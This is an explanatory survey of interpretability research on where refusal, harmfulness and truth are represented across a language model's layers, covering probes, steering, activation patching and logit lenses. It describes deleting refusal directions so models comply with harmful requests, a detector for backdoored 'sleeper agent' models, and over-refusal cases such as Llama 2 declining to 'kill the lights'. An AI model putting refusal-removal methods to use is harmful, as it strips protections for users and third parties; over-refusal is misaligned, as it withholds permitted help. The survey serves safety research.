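# Where safety-relevant concepts appear in the layers of a language model, and where interventions on them work best

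## Layers, directions and the ways to read or change them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The text passes through a fixed sequence of processing steps called layers, usually a few dozen. Between layers, the model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers, and interpretability is the study of those numbers. Some of them track things that matter for safety, such as whether a request is harmful, whether a refusal is coming, whether a statement is true, and which persona the replies have drifted into.

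Researchers can read safety-relevant concepts from a model's activations, and they can also change those activations while the model runs to see whether the output changes. How well each works depends heavily on the layer. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests with little compute has to choose which layer to monitor, and one who wants to steer a model away from a dangerous answer has to choose which layer to change. The best layer may differ between the two tasks.

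### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a fragment or a punctuation mark. The word "table" can be one token or the pair "ta" and "ble", as Busigin and Pinter note in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026). Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 numbers.

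Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites what it finds: each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

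leaving out a rescaling step. The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and its value after a particular layer is the hidden state at that layer. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The highest score marks the likeliest next token.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so whatever layer 5 writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Information can therefore remain in the stream long after the last computation that used it.

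Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them need relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the total. Layer 12 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.375, the same as layer 30 in an 80-layer model. There is some evidence that relative depth is a sensible basis for comparison. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, fitted linear maps from every layer of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to every layer of its larger relative, Qwen 2.5 14B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. That is one pair from one family, so it supports only rough comparisons. Differences in numbering also make comparisons slightly less precise. For example, Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.

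### A direction in two dimensions

Most work on safety concepts relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that how far a state lies along that direction reflects how much of the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts. Researchers have also found features that curve or spread over several dimensions.

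Suppose a hidden state had two entries, $x$ and $y$, instead of thousands, and that six statements produced these (invented) hidden states at some layer:

| Statement | Hidden state $(x, y)$ | Score $3x - y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1) | 11 |
| Two is even | (5, 3) | 12 |
| Iron is a metal | (3, 2) | 7 |
| Paris is in Peru | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Two is odd | (0, 3) | −3 |
| Iron is a gas | (2, 4) | 2 |

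The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference in means, $v = (3, -1)$. Multiplying a hidden state by $v$ entry by entry and summing gives the score in the last column. The point halfway between the two averages scores 5, and a cutoff of 5 classifies all six statements correctly. A new statement at (4, 4) would score 8 and be classified as true.

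A linear probe also compares a weighted sum with a threshold, but its weights are trained to minimise errors on labelled examples. Its direction can differ from the difference in means on real data, because the difference in means ignores how widely each class scatters around its average. Readability at a layer is the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. Because a probe has thousands of weights, it can also fit chance patterns in its training set. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Barez and colleagues call for such baselines to be standard practice.

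Steering uses the same direction to change the hidden state. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces the hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, "Paris is in Peru" moves from (1, 2) to (4, 1), the original position of "Paris is in France". With $\alpha = 0.5$, it moves to (2.5, 1.5) and scores 6, just over the threshold. With $\alpha = 5$, it moves to (16, −3), far from any state the later layers received in training, and a real model's output tends to become incoherent when steered that far. Good steering studies therefore check that the text stays coherent as well as that the behaviour changes.

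One can also delete a direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

Deleting the direction from (4, 1) gives (0.7, 2.1), which scores zero. In this example, zero falls on the false side of the cut, so it is not a neutral score. Deletion and steering are different experiments, and a direction may pass one and fail the other.

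### Present in the hidden state, or used

A probe that scores 95% shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. For some purposes, presence is enough. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A difference in means, computed from contrast pairs as generic as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes or no, separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99% (chance is 50%). Because the direction was only needed to detect triggered inputs, it did not matter whether the model itself used it.

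Whether a model uses the information a probe reads matters to anyone who wants to change the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, in a task where the prompt told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the hidden state into candidate features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which had 16,384 items here. They then ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false margin. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

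Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing the same numbers of features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading nearly five times as much as removing the shared ones, so a good part of what the probe picked up had little effect on the answer. The test covers one model, one layer and one task, but the ordering was the same in five repetitions and on held-out statements.

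Models also differ in how strongly the directions that reveal a concept control the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly readable in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions that revealed them only weakly controlled the output words. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models trained to count objects, swapping some middle-layer hidden states between images changed the answer, although probes could recover little of the count from those states.

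If steering a model by adding a direction changes its behaviour, that is evidence that the direction has influence. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces that behaviour, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally take. A direction found on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

### Activation patching

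Activation patching does not require choosing a direction. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run finish. If the output moves towards the first run's output, the copied state contained information that the output depends on. The same procedure works on smaller parts, such as the update that one attention block adds.

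Busigin and Pinter used patching to find where Llama 2 7B assembles words from fragments. They split "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". For "poor", the hidden state near the top of the stack closely resembled the one for the word as a single token. For "error", the model largely failed to produce such a match. Both words end in the same fragment, so the difference between the two runs must come from the first fragment. Over 6,409 such pairs of words, the average similarity to the successful run's word was 0.95 in the successful run and 0.43 in the failing run before patching. Copying the layer 1 attention update from the successful run into the failing one closed 53% of that gap, raising the similarity to about 0.7. Patches before layer 1 had no effect, and patching later attention updates added little.

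The direction of copying changes what the result means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes denoising as copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. If a model has two routes that can each trigger a refusal by marking a request as harmful, denoising either one restores the refusal, but noising only one makes it look irrelevant because the other still triggers the refusal.

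The results of activation patching also depend on how the input is corrupted and how the output is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that these choices changed which parts of the model appeared responsible for a behaviour. Some corruptions seemed to push the model into states it would never reach on ordinary text.

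The results at both ends of a depth profile from patching are also known in advance. Copying the final token's whole hidden state from one input to the other at the last layer transfers the output completely, because the model computes the output from that vector alone. Copying the final token's embedding has no effect when both inputs end in the same token. The informative result is the depth between these ends at which the effect begins. Because a whole hidden state carries everything at that position, a successful patch does not show which feature caused the effect.

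### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, multiplies the hidden state at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as though that layer were the last. This gives a ranking of next tokens at each layer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads "A B C A B", and the token C may enter the top twenty at layer 6 but reach first place only at the end. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that early rankings consist mostly of common tokens, a statistical default that later layers revise using context.

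The logit lens assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last layer, which is sometimes false. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) could not use it to get plausible predictions from models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so they trained a small correction for each layer. Barez and colleagues object that such a correction may hide the intermediate steps researchers want to see, because it is fitted to reproduce the final output.

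A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the hidden state would shift present and future output, averaged over many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lens's readouts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, show abstract concepts in a band after that, and show the next token in the last few. It is unclear how well the method works on small models. In *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, it performed worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

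A lens shows which tokens a hidden state already makes likely. It can miss a concept that is fully present but has no single obvious token, and it may show a token that has no effect on the model's later computation.

### Four proposed stages

These tools give different profiles across layers, and several researchers have tried to explain the profiles by assigning functions to ranges of layers. The best-known attempt is by Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They began by deleting one layer at a time, or swapping two neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and comparing the predictions with those of the intact models.

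With no retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions. The damage was concentrated at the ends. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and in some models so was swapping the last two, while the middle tolerated both treatments well. Swapping did less harm than deleting. Lad and colleagues combined this with probes, the logit lens and counts of specialised neurons in models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and proposed four stages:

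| Stage | Rough position | Proposed job | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Join fragments and neighbouring tokens into words and names | Great sensitivity to deletion; attention stays close by |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features that depend on context | Probes improve while the logit lens shows no confident next token |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens multiply; the logit-lens ranking narrows |
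| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Remove leftovers and unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress tokens take over; MLP updates grow |

The border between the second and third stages is based on two measurements. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. The logit lens's predictions of the next token stayed uncertain until about the midpoint, then began to settle. So the word's meaning is available well before the model turns it into a prediction. Token-promoting neurons were most common at a relative depth of about 0.85.

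Of the four stages, detokenization has the firmest independent support. Busigin and Pinter used patching to locate it in the first 6 to 30% of layers across twelve models from eight families. Its length depended on how the model encodes word order. It spanned one to five layers with rotary encoding, which is more common today, and five to ten with the older learned positions. There is also a theoretical result from *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), in which a transformer trained on artificial, hierarchically generated text came to hold the most abstract information in its middle layers and used the second half of its layers to refine the prediction. So the layout can arise from the structure of the data alone, though natural language is much messier than this artificial text.

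Lad and colleagues present the scheme as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that two stages can overlap within one layer, and that individual tokens may differ from the average. The deletion result does not show that the middle layers are unimportant, or that a vector added there would have little effect, because removing a middle layer takes away only that layer's own update and leaves the earlier layers' updates in place.

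Csordás and colleagues argue for a simpler division of layers with a sharper boundary. In Llama 3.1 70B, on grade-school maths problems, the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream dropped abruptly near the middle. Layers before that point mostly erased existing content, while later layers mostly strengthened it. When they skipped one layer at a time, skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what later layers computed, but it affected the model's next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early layer did. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

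This last experiment skips layers to test directly whether their function changes. Lad and colleagues infer the change from correlations such as falling attention to the previous five tokens, which Csordás and colleagues point out could equally mean attention to more distant tokens. However, most of Csordás and colleagues' measurements use only ten prompts, and models tolerate missing layers least in maths, so the exact position of the change needs checking before it is applied to requests for dangerous advice.

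### Two curves over depth

The stage hypothesis makes a fairly definite prediction for safety concepts. Harmfulness and truth are properties of whole sentences, so a probe for them should do poorly while the model is still joining fragments, improve during feature engineering, and be reliable by the end of that stage, at around layer 16 of 32. Adding a direction should work while later layers can still build on it. Once prediction ensembling has begun, fewer layers remain to turn "this is harmful" into a different answer. Adding the direction then might still raise the score of a word like "Sorry", but it would affect the model's word choice more than its judgement. The results of Csordás and colleagues also suggest that a late change made only at the prompt tokens should hardly affect the reply tokens, whereas one repeated at every new token could.

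Testing this requires two curves, both plotted across layers. The first shows readability, the accuracy of a probe trained separately at each layer. The second shows the steering effect, the change in some behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests refused, when the experimenter adds a direction at that layer alone. The curves can peak at different layers, and in several of the cases below they do. Information can remain in the residual stream after the model has used it, which keeps the first curve high after the second has fallen.

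Both curves are easy to get wrong. Probe accuracy often saturates, and if it is 98 or 99% at ten layers in a row, the choice of "best" layer is mostly noise. For steering, the residual stream grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length is a large push at layer 5 and a small one at layer 60. A steering curve may then fall only because the push gets relatively smaller, unless the experimenter scales the vector to the typical size of the hidden state at each layer or tries several strengths. Both curves also depend on the choice of token, since a concept may become readable at the word that makes a request harmful several layers before it becomes readable at the request's last token.

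## Refusal in thirteen chat models

Chat models tend to decline harmful requests in a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so refusals are easy to count. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) searched for a direction that controls refusal in thirteen open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Much later work on refusal starts from their method, including its rules about which layers to consider.

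### One direction and one layer per model

The researchers began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. A chat model's input format adds a few fixed tokens after the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. When the model reaches these tokens, it has already processed the whole request. At each of these tokens, and at every layer, the researchers computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Each difference is a candidate direction, so a 32-layer model with five such tokens yields 160 candidates.

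They then tested every candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. To avoid generating full replies, they measured the log-odds that a reply would start with a token typical of refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They chose the candidate whose deletion lowered these log-odds most on harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding it had to raise the average log-odds on harmless instructions above zero, deleting it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers.

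To induce refusals, the researchers added the selected vector, at its original length, to every token's hidden state at the one layer it came from. The models then refused everyday instructions they normally answered. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. Deleting that vector's direction from the hidden states made the models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Because the deletion covered every layer at once, only the addition experiment gives evidence about where an intervention works.

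The table gives the layer they selected for each model. They count layers from zero and take the hidden state as it enters the layer, so "12 of 32" means twelve layers have already run. The last column gives the average log-odds of a refusal on harmless instructions after they add the vector.

| Model | Selected layer | Relative depth | Log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | 5.2 |
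| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | 2.8 |
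| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | 1.9 |

The selected layers cluster around the middle of the network but vary widely. Nine of the thirteen models have theirs at a relative depth between 0.44 and 0.65, and the median is 0.56. The three models with 80 layers have theirs at layers 21, 25 and 62. Relative depth is an unreliable guide even within a family. In Llama 2 it goes from 0.44 to 0.65 to 0.26 as the models get larger, so scaling up from the 13B model would put the 70B model's layer at around 52, more than thirty layers too late.

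The last column varies even more. A log-odds of 7.7 means odds of more than 2,000 to one that the reply opens like a refusal, while 0.1 is barely better than even. Layers were ranked by the effect of deletion, and adding only had to clear a threshold, so adding may work better at a layer other than the one selected. The table gives one point per model and doesn't show how the effect of adding varies across layers. Differences between model families may not hold across studies. Gemma was among the easiest to push into refusing here, but *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports the largest increases in Llama and the smallest in Gemma.

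The direction's meaning is also uncertain. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could encode "harm" or "danger", and harmfulness may have its own direction.

### The excluded last fifth

The rule excludes late layers because a direction close to the unembedding may do little more than raise or lower the score of a particular token. Removing such a direction could stop the model from starting a reply with "I" or "As", which would look like an end to refusals on the first-token measure. Arditi and colleagues wanted a higher-level feature, and a check on Llama 3 8B suggests that they found one. With their chosen direction removed, the model could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for that exact sentence.

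This rule is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes late layers, so their results cannot show that those layers are worse. In an 80-layer model the rule allows layers 0 to 63, and the layer chosen for Qwen 72B, layer 62, is the second-to-last of those. That is so close to the cutoff that the best layer may well lie beyond it.

Later work has kept the same restriction. *ASRU* (2026), which combines steering with unlearning in models that process images and text, searches only intermediate layers, "following prior work", and chooses layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B. Agreement among papers that report a middle layer as best may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems, since they may not have chosen which layers to search independently of one another.

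Some experiments did include late layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) measured how well a refusal direction separated harmful from benign prompts at all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, and steered with it at eight of them. In the first three layers, the separation was 65 to 88% and steering had no effect or a slightly negative one. From layer 8 to the final layer, 15, both the separation and the steering effect were high. Billa's method recommended layer 13, which the last-fifth rule would have excluded. The test used one small model and 80 prompts, and it scored most layers by token probabilities, which a late direction can shift without changing the rest of the reply. However, steering at layer 13 also changed full replies from refusing to complying, so its effect was not limited to the first word.

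*Refusal Steering* (2025) also points to later layers. In the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B, the correlation between hidden states and refusal on sensitive topics peaked at 0.835 at layer 42, in the upper part of the stack. This correlation measures how well refusal can be read from the hidden states, so it doesn't show whether steering at an earlier layer would have worked as well.

### Selecting the layer from hidden states

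First-token scoring makes mistakes, because a reply that opens with "I" may be "I can do that" rather than a refusal. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) selected directions without looking at the output. It first found the tenth of a model's layers where the average states for harmful and harmless prompts pointed in the most different directions. It then added each candidate direction while the model processed harmless prompts, and measured how closely the states in those layers resembled those for harmful prompts. It also deleted each candidate while the model processed harmful prompts, and measured the resemblance to the states for harmless ones. It selected the candidate with the highest combined similarity.

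They compared this criterion with the original one on eight models, most of them newer than those in the table. In the seven where both gave an answer, the selected layers differed by at most one:

| Model | First-token criterion | Hidden-state criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 | 15 |
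| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 23 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 | 14 |

A further test also suggests that the choice of layer is not an artefact of looking for refusal phrases. Siu and colleagues gave six models a system prompt that made them refuse everything in the selection data, so the output text no longer distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. They applied the direction in two ways to each model, and in ten of the twelve cases the method chose the same token and layer as before. But they also discarded the last fifth of the layers, so the agreement between the two criteria is not evidence against late layers.

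The best layer for intervening on refusal depends partly on how the direction is applied, and changing this moved the selected layer further than changing the selection criterion did. Plain deletion sets the score along the direction to zero, while affine editing resets it to its average on harmless prompts. In all seven models, the hidden-state criterion selected a later layer with affine editing than with plain deletion, by one to eight layers. The selected layer moved from 10 to 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 49 to 57 in Qwen2.5 72B.

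In the eighth model, Gemma 2 27B, the original criterion found no acceptable direction. The hidden-state criterion selected layer 0, but adding the direction from that layer produced almost no refusals. With affine editing, the same criterion selected layer 21, and the model refused 76% of harmless prompts. An automatic search can return a layer whose direction has almost no effect, so researchers still need to test the result by steering.

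### Cutting false refusals

Steering can also make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. Llama 2 7B, when asked how to kill the lights in a room, apologised and said it could not help to harm any living thing, including lights. In *SCANS* (2025), Cao, Yang and Zhao tried to reduce such errors in two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models.

Researchers computed steering directions as the difference in mean hidden states between 64 harmful and 64 benign questions, and divided the layers into three roughly equal groups. They chose which group to steer by multiplying the directions by the unembedding matrix, much as the logit lens does with hidden states. In Llama 2 7B, the direction from layers 10 to 20 favoured tokens such as "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot", while those from the earlier and later groups favoured unrelated fragments. They therefore steered the middle group. They subtracted the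 direction when a separate classifier, also based on hidden states, judged the request benign, and added it when the classifier judged the request harmful.

The refusal rate on safe prompts fell by an average of 24.7 percentage points on XSTest and 26.3 on OKTest, two benchmarks of false refusals. On XSTest it fell from 58% to 9.2% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 16.8% to 9.2% in Vicuna 13B, which had fewer false refusals to remove. However, Llama 2 7B also refused fewer unsafe XSTest prompts, 93.5% instead of 100%, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 47.2% to 40.5%. The 13B models lost less than one point on MMLU.

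Cao and colleagues also steered the early and late groups for comparison, which makes this one of the few direct tests of depth for refusal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

| Model and steered layers | Perplexity | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OKTest | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, early | 2,946 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
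| Llama 2 7B, middle | 9.3 | 9.2% | 0.3% | 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, late | 8.2 | 12.0% | 7.0% | 98.9% |
| Vicuna 7B, early | 15,433 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Vicuna 7B, middle | 11.5 | 5.6% | 3.0% | 99.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, late | 7.9 | 7.6% | 2.3% | 93.4% |

Steering early layers ruined the text, but about ten layers were steered at once, and weaker steering might have left the text intact. Middle and late layers performed much more similarly than the method's focus on the middle would suggest. Middle layers did better on most of the refusal measures, while late layers did less damage to fluency and did slightly better on OKTest in Vicuna. The late group, layers 21 to 31, includes the layers that the other searches left out.

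The classifier is important because a single refusal direction does not separate false refusals from justified ones well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that deleting a general refusal direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests more than it suppressed false refusals. Probes in the same study distinguished falsely refused prompts from answered ones with accuracy that rose through the middle layers. Directions fitted to particular tasks removed the false refusals while preserving more of the justified ones.

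### Whether refusal sits in one layer

Although Arditi and colleagues selected one layer per model, a small independent replication from 2026 found that no single layer was necessary for suppressing refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. The replication used a separate direction for each layer. When the experimenter deleted these one at a time, layer 12 had the largest effect, and this was also the layer Arditi and colleagues had selected for Llama 3 8B. But deleting the directions at every layer except 12 worked as well as deleting all 32.

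But leaving out layer 12 is a fairly weak test. If neighbouring layers have similar directions, the deletion at layer 13 removes whatever layer 12 left in the residual stream. The result is equally consistent with a signal that persists through many layers and with many layers that each compute refusal on their own. It also comes from one model, and the scoring relied on keywords. Before any steering, the keyword list flagged 15 of 100 replies to harmless prompts as refusals, but a manual check found no refusals among them.

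Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from two safety-trained models into matching models without that training, and counted how many refusals transferred. Copying MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying attention weights. When they added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, each time choosing the block that increased refusals most, they picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. In a model like Llama 3 8B, those layers write to the residual stream just before the point where Arditi and colleagues took their direction.

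Those middle layers were not enough by themselves to restore refusal. In the Llama pair, copying all the weights of five consecutive middle layers restored none of 30 refusals on any of three benchmarks, while copying the MLP weights of every layer restored 21, 4 and 17. In five of the six searches, the number of refusals fell at some point as more blocks were added, so a block's contribution depends on which others are present. The test sets were small, but the results give little support to the idea that one layer produces refusal on its own.

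A refusal signal that appears at many layers can still be a single point of failure if it runs along the same direction at all of them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains models to develop several refusal directions, each able to trigger a refusal without the others. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a partial backup in that text. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that the written reasoning and the residual stream together carry refusal in such models, and that steering the hidden states had less effect when the reasoning text stayed fixed.

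## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal directions by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this comparison can't separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. To separate them, researchers need cases where one occurs without the other, such as a harmful request that the model answers.

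If recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate, they may also arise at different depths. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, outline three steps. Early and middle layers determine whether a request calls for a refusal (detection), middle layers write the result along the refusal direction (decision), and later layers turn it into words such as "I'm sorry" (expression). They offer this as a rough picture, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

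### Harm at the last word of the request

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared hidden states at two tokens in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. The first was the last token of the user's instruction, where the model has processed the whole request, and the second was the last of the fixed template tokens that follow the instruction.

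At each layer, researchers averaged each model's hidden states for harmful requests it refused, and separately for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the states for harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the instruction's last token, both of these kinds of request were closer to the average that matched their harmfulness. At the last token of the chat template, they were closer to the average that matched whether the model refused. When results were averaged over the middle layers, the instruction's last token was the only position examined where both kinds grouped by harmfulness in every model.

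Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the grouping at the template token. The model may have answered some harmful requests because it misclassified them as harmless, in which case both tokens could encode harmfulness. They therefore took a harmfulness direction from the instruction token and a refusal direction from the template token, and steered with each. The two directions were nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates alone could not distinguish them.

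The test that does distinguish them reverses the usual meaning of the answer. The researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
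| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bottom-right cell is the most informative: with the refusal direction added, the model denied that making a bomb could cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have strengthened the answer "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the direction mostly carries a shallow refusal signal. That is hard to reconcile with a check by Arditi and colleagues, in which Llama 3 8B could still write a standard refusal sentence on request after its refusal direction was removed. Adding a direction may have different effects from removing it, and "No" is also a common way to open a refusal.

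*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a similar split in S1.1-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning. On a classification task, subtracting a compliance direction produced "I cannot assist", while subtracting a perceived-harmfulness direction produced "it is safe".

Zhao and colleagues chose these two tokens because models refused far less when the template tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated that experiment on 18 models and found that most of the drop in refusals came from incoherent replies, not from compliance, which weakens this part of the original argument.

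### When the score starts to follow the model's own decision

Mishra and colleagues also developed a test that gives a depth profile for the decision. It uses the fact that models disagree about which prompts to refuse. They scored each prompt by how much closer its hidden state lay to a model's harmful average than to its harmless one. Then, for two models A and B, they kept only the prompts that exactly one of them refused. Let $\pi_A$ be the probability that a prompt A refused gets a higher score from A's hidden states than a prompt A answered, and $\pi_B$ the same for B. The statistic is

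$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1.$$

If both scores only track how alarming a prompt looks, then the better they predict A's refusals, the worse they predict B's, by the same amount, because B answered exactly the prompts that A refused. For example, if $\pi_A$ is 0.7, then $\pi_B$ is 0.3 and $\Pi$ is zero. $\Pi$ rises above zero when each model's score follows that model's own behaviour.

Across 13 models with usable refusal labels, the median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the instruction's last token and 0.23 at the last template token, while the model's own probability of opening with a refusal gave 0.45. When Mishra and colleagues read the last template token one layer at a time, $\Pi$ was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of layers and between 0.23 and 0.26 in the last 30%. On a second set of reworded prompts, $\Pi$ began to rise 40% to 50% of the way through the layers, which is roughly where the refusal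 layers selected by Arditi and colleagues cluster.

One harmless prompt asks for synonyms of "happy" that the user "can murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, and the score flagged it only at the instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and the score flagged it only at the template token. The separation is not perfect, because the instruction-token score on harmless prompts still partly correlated with the model's refusals in six of the 15 models.

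### How similar the two directions are across layers

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured how the similarity between a model's harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth. They computed each direction as the difference in mean activations between 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the instruction's last token for harmfulness and a template token for refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaks near layer 12 and drops through layers 20 to 28.

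Both directions are computed from the same prompts, but at different tokens. The cosine similarity between them would be expected to peak at layer 12 if attention copied a harm signal forward to the template token at about that depth. The later drop could mean that the template token's activations were by then used to prepare the reply, but it could also occur if the model stored the same information in different formats at the two tokens.

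Chua and colleagues then computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. The reply harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's states when it writes harmful text and when it writes harmless text. The reply refusal direction is the difference between its states when it refuses and when it writes harmful text. To get the harmful text, they deleted the original refusal direction so that the model would comply. In Llama 3.1 8B, all four directions are similar at layer 12. At layer 27, each concept's prompt and reply directions still align, but the harmfulness directions are nearly at right angles to the refusal directions.

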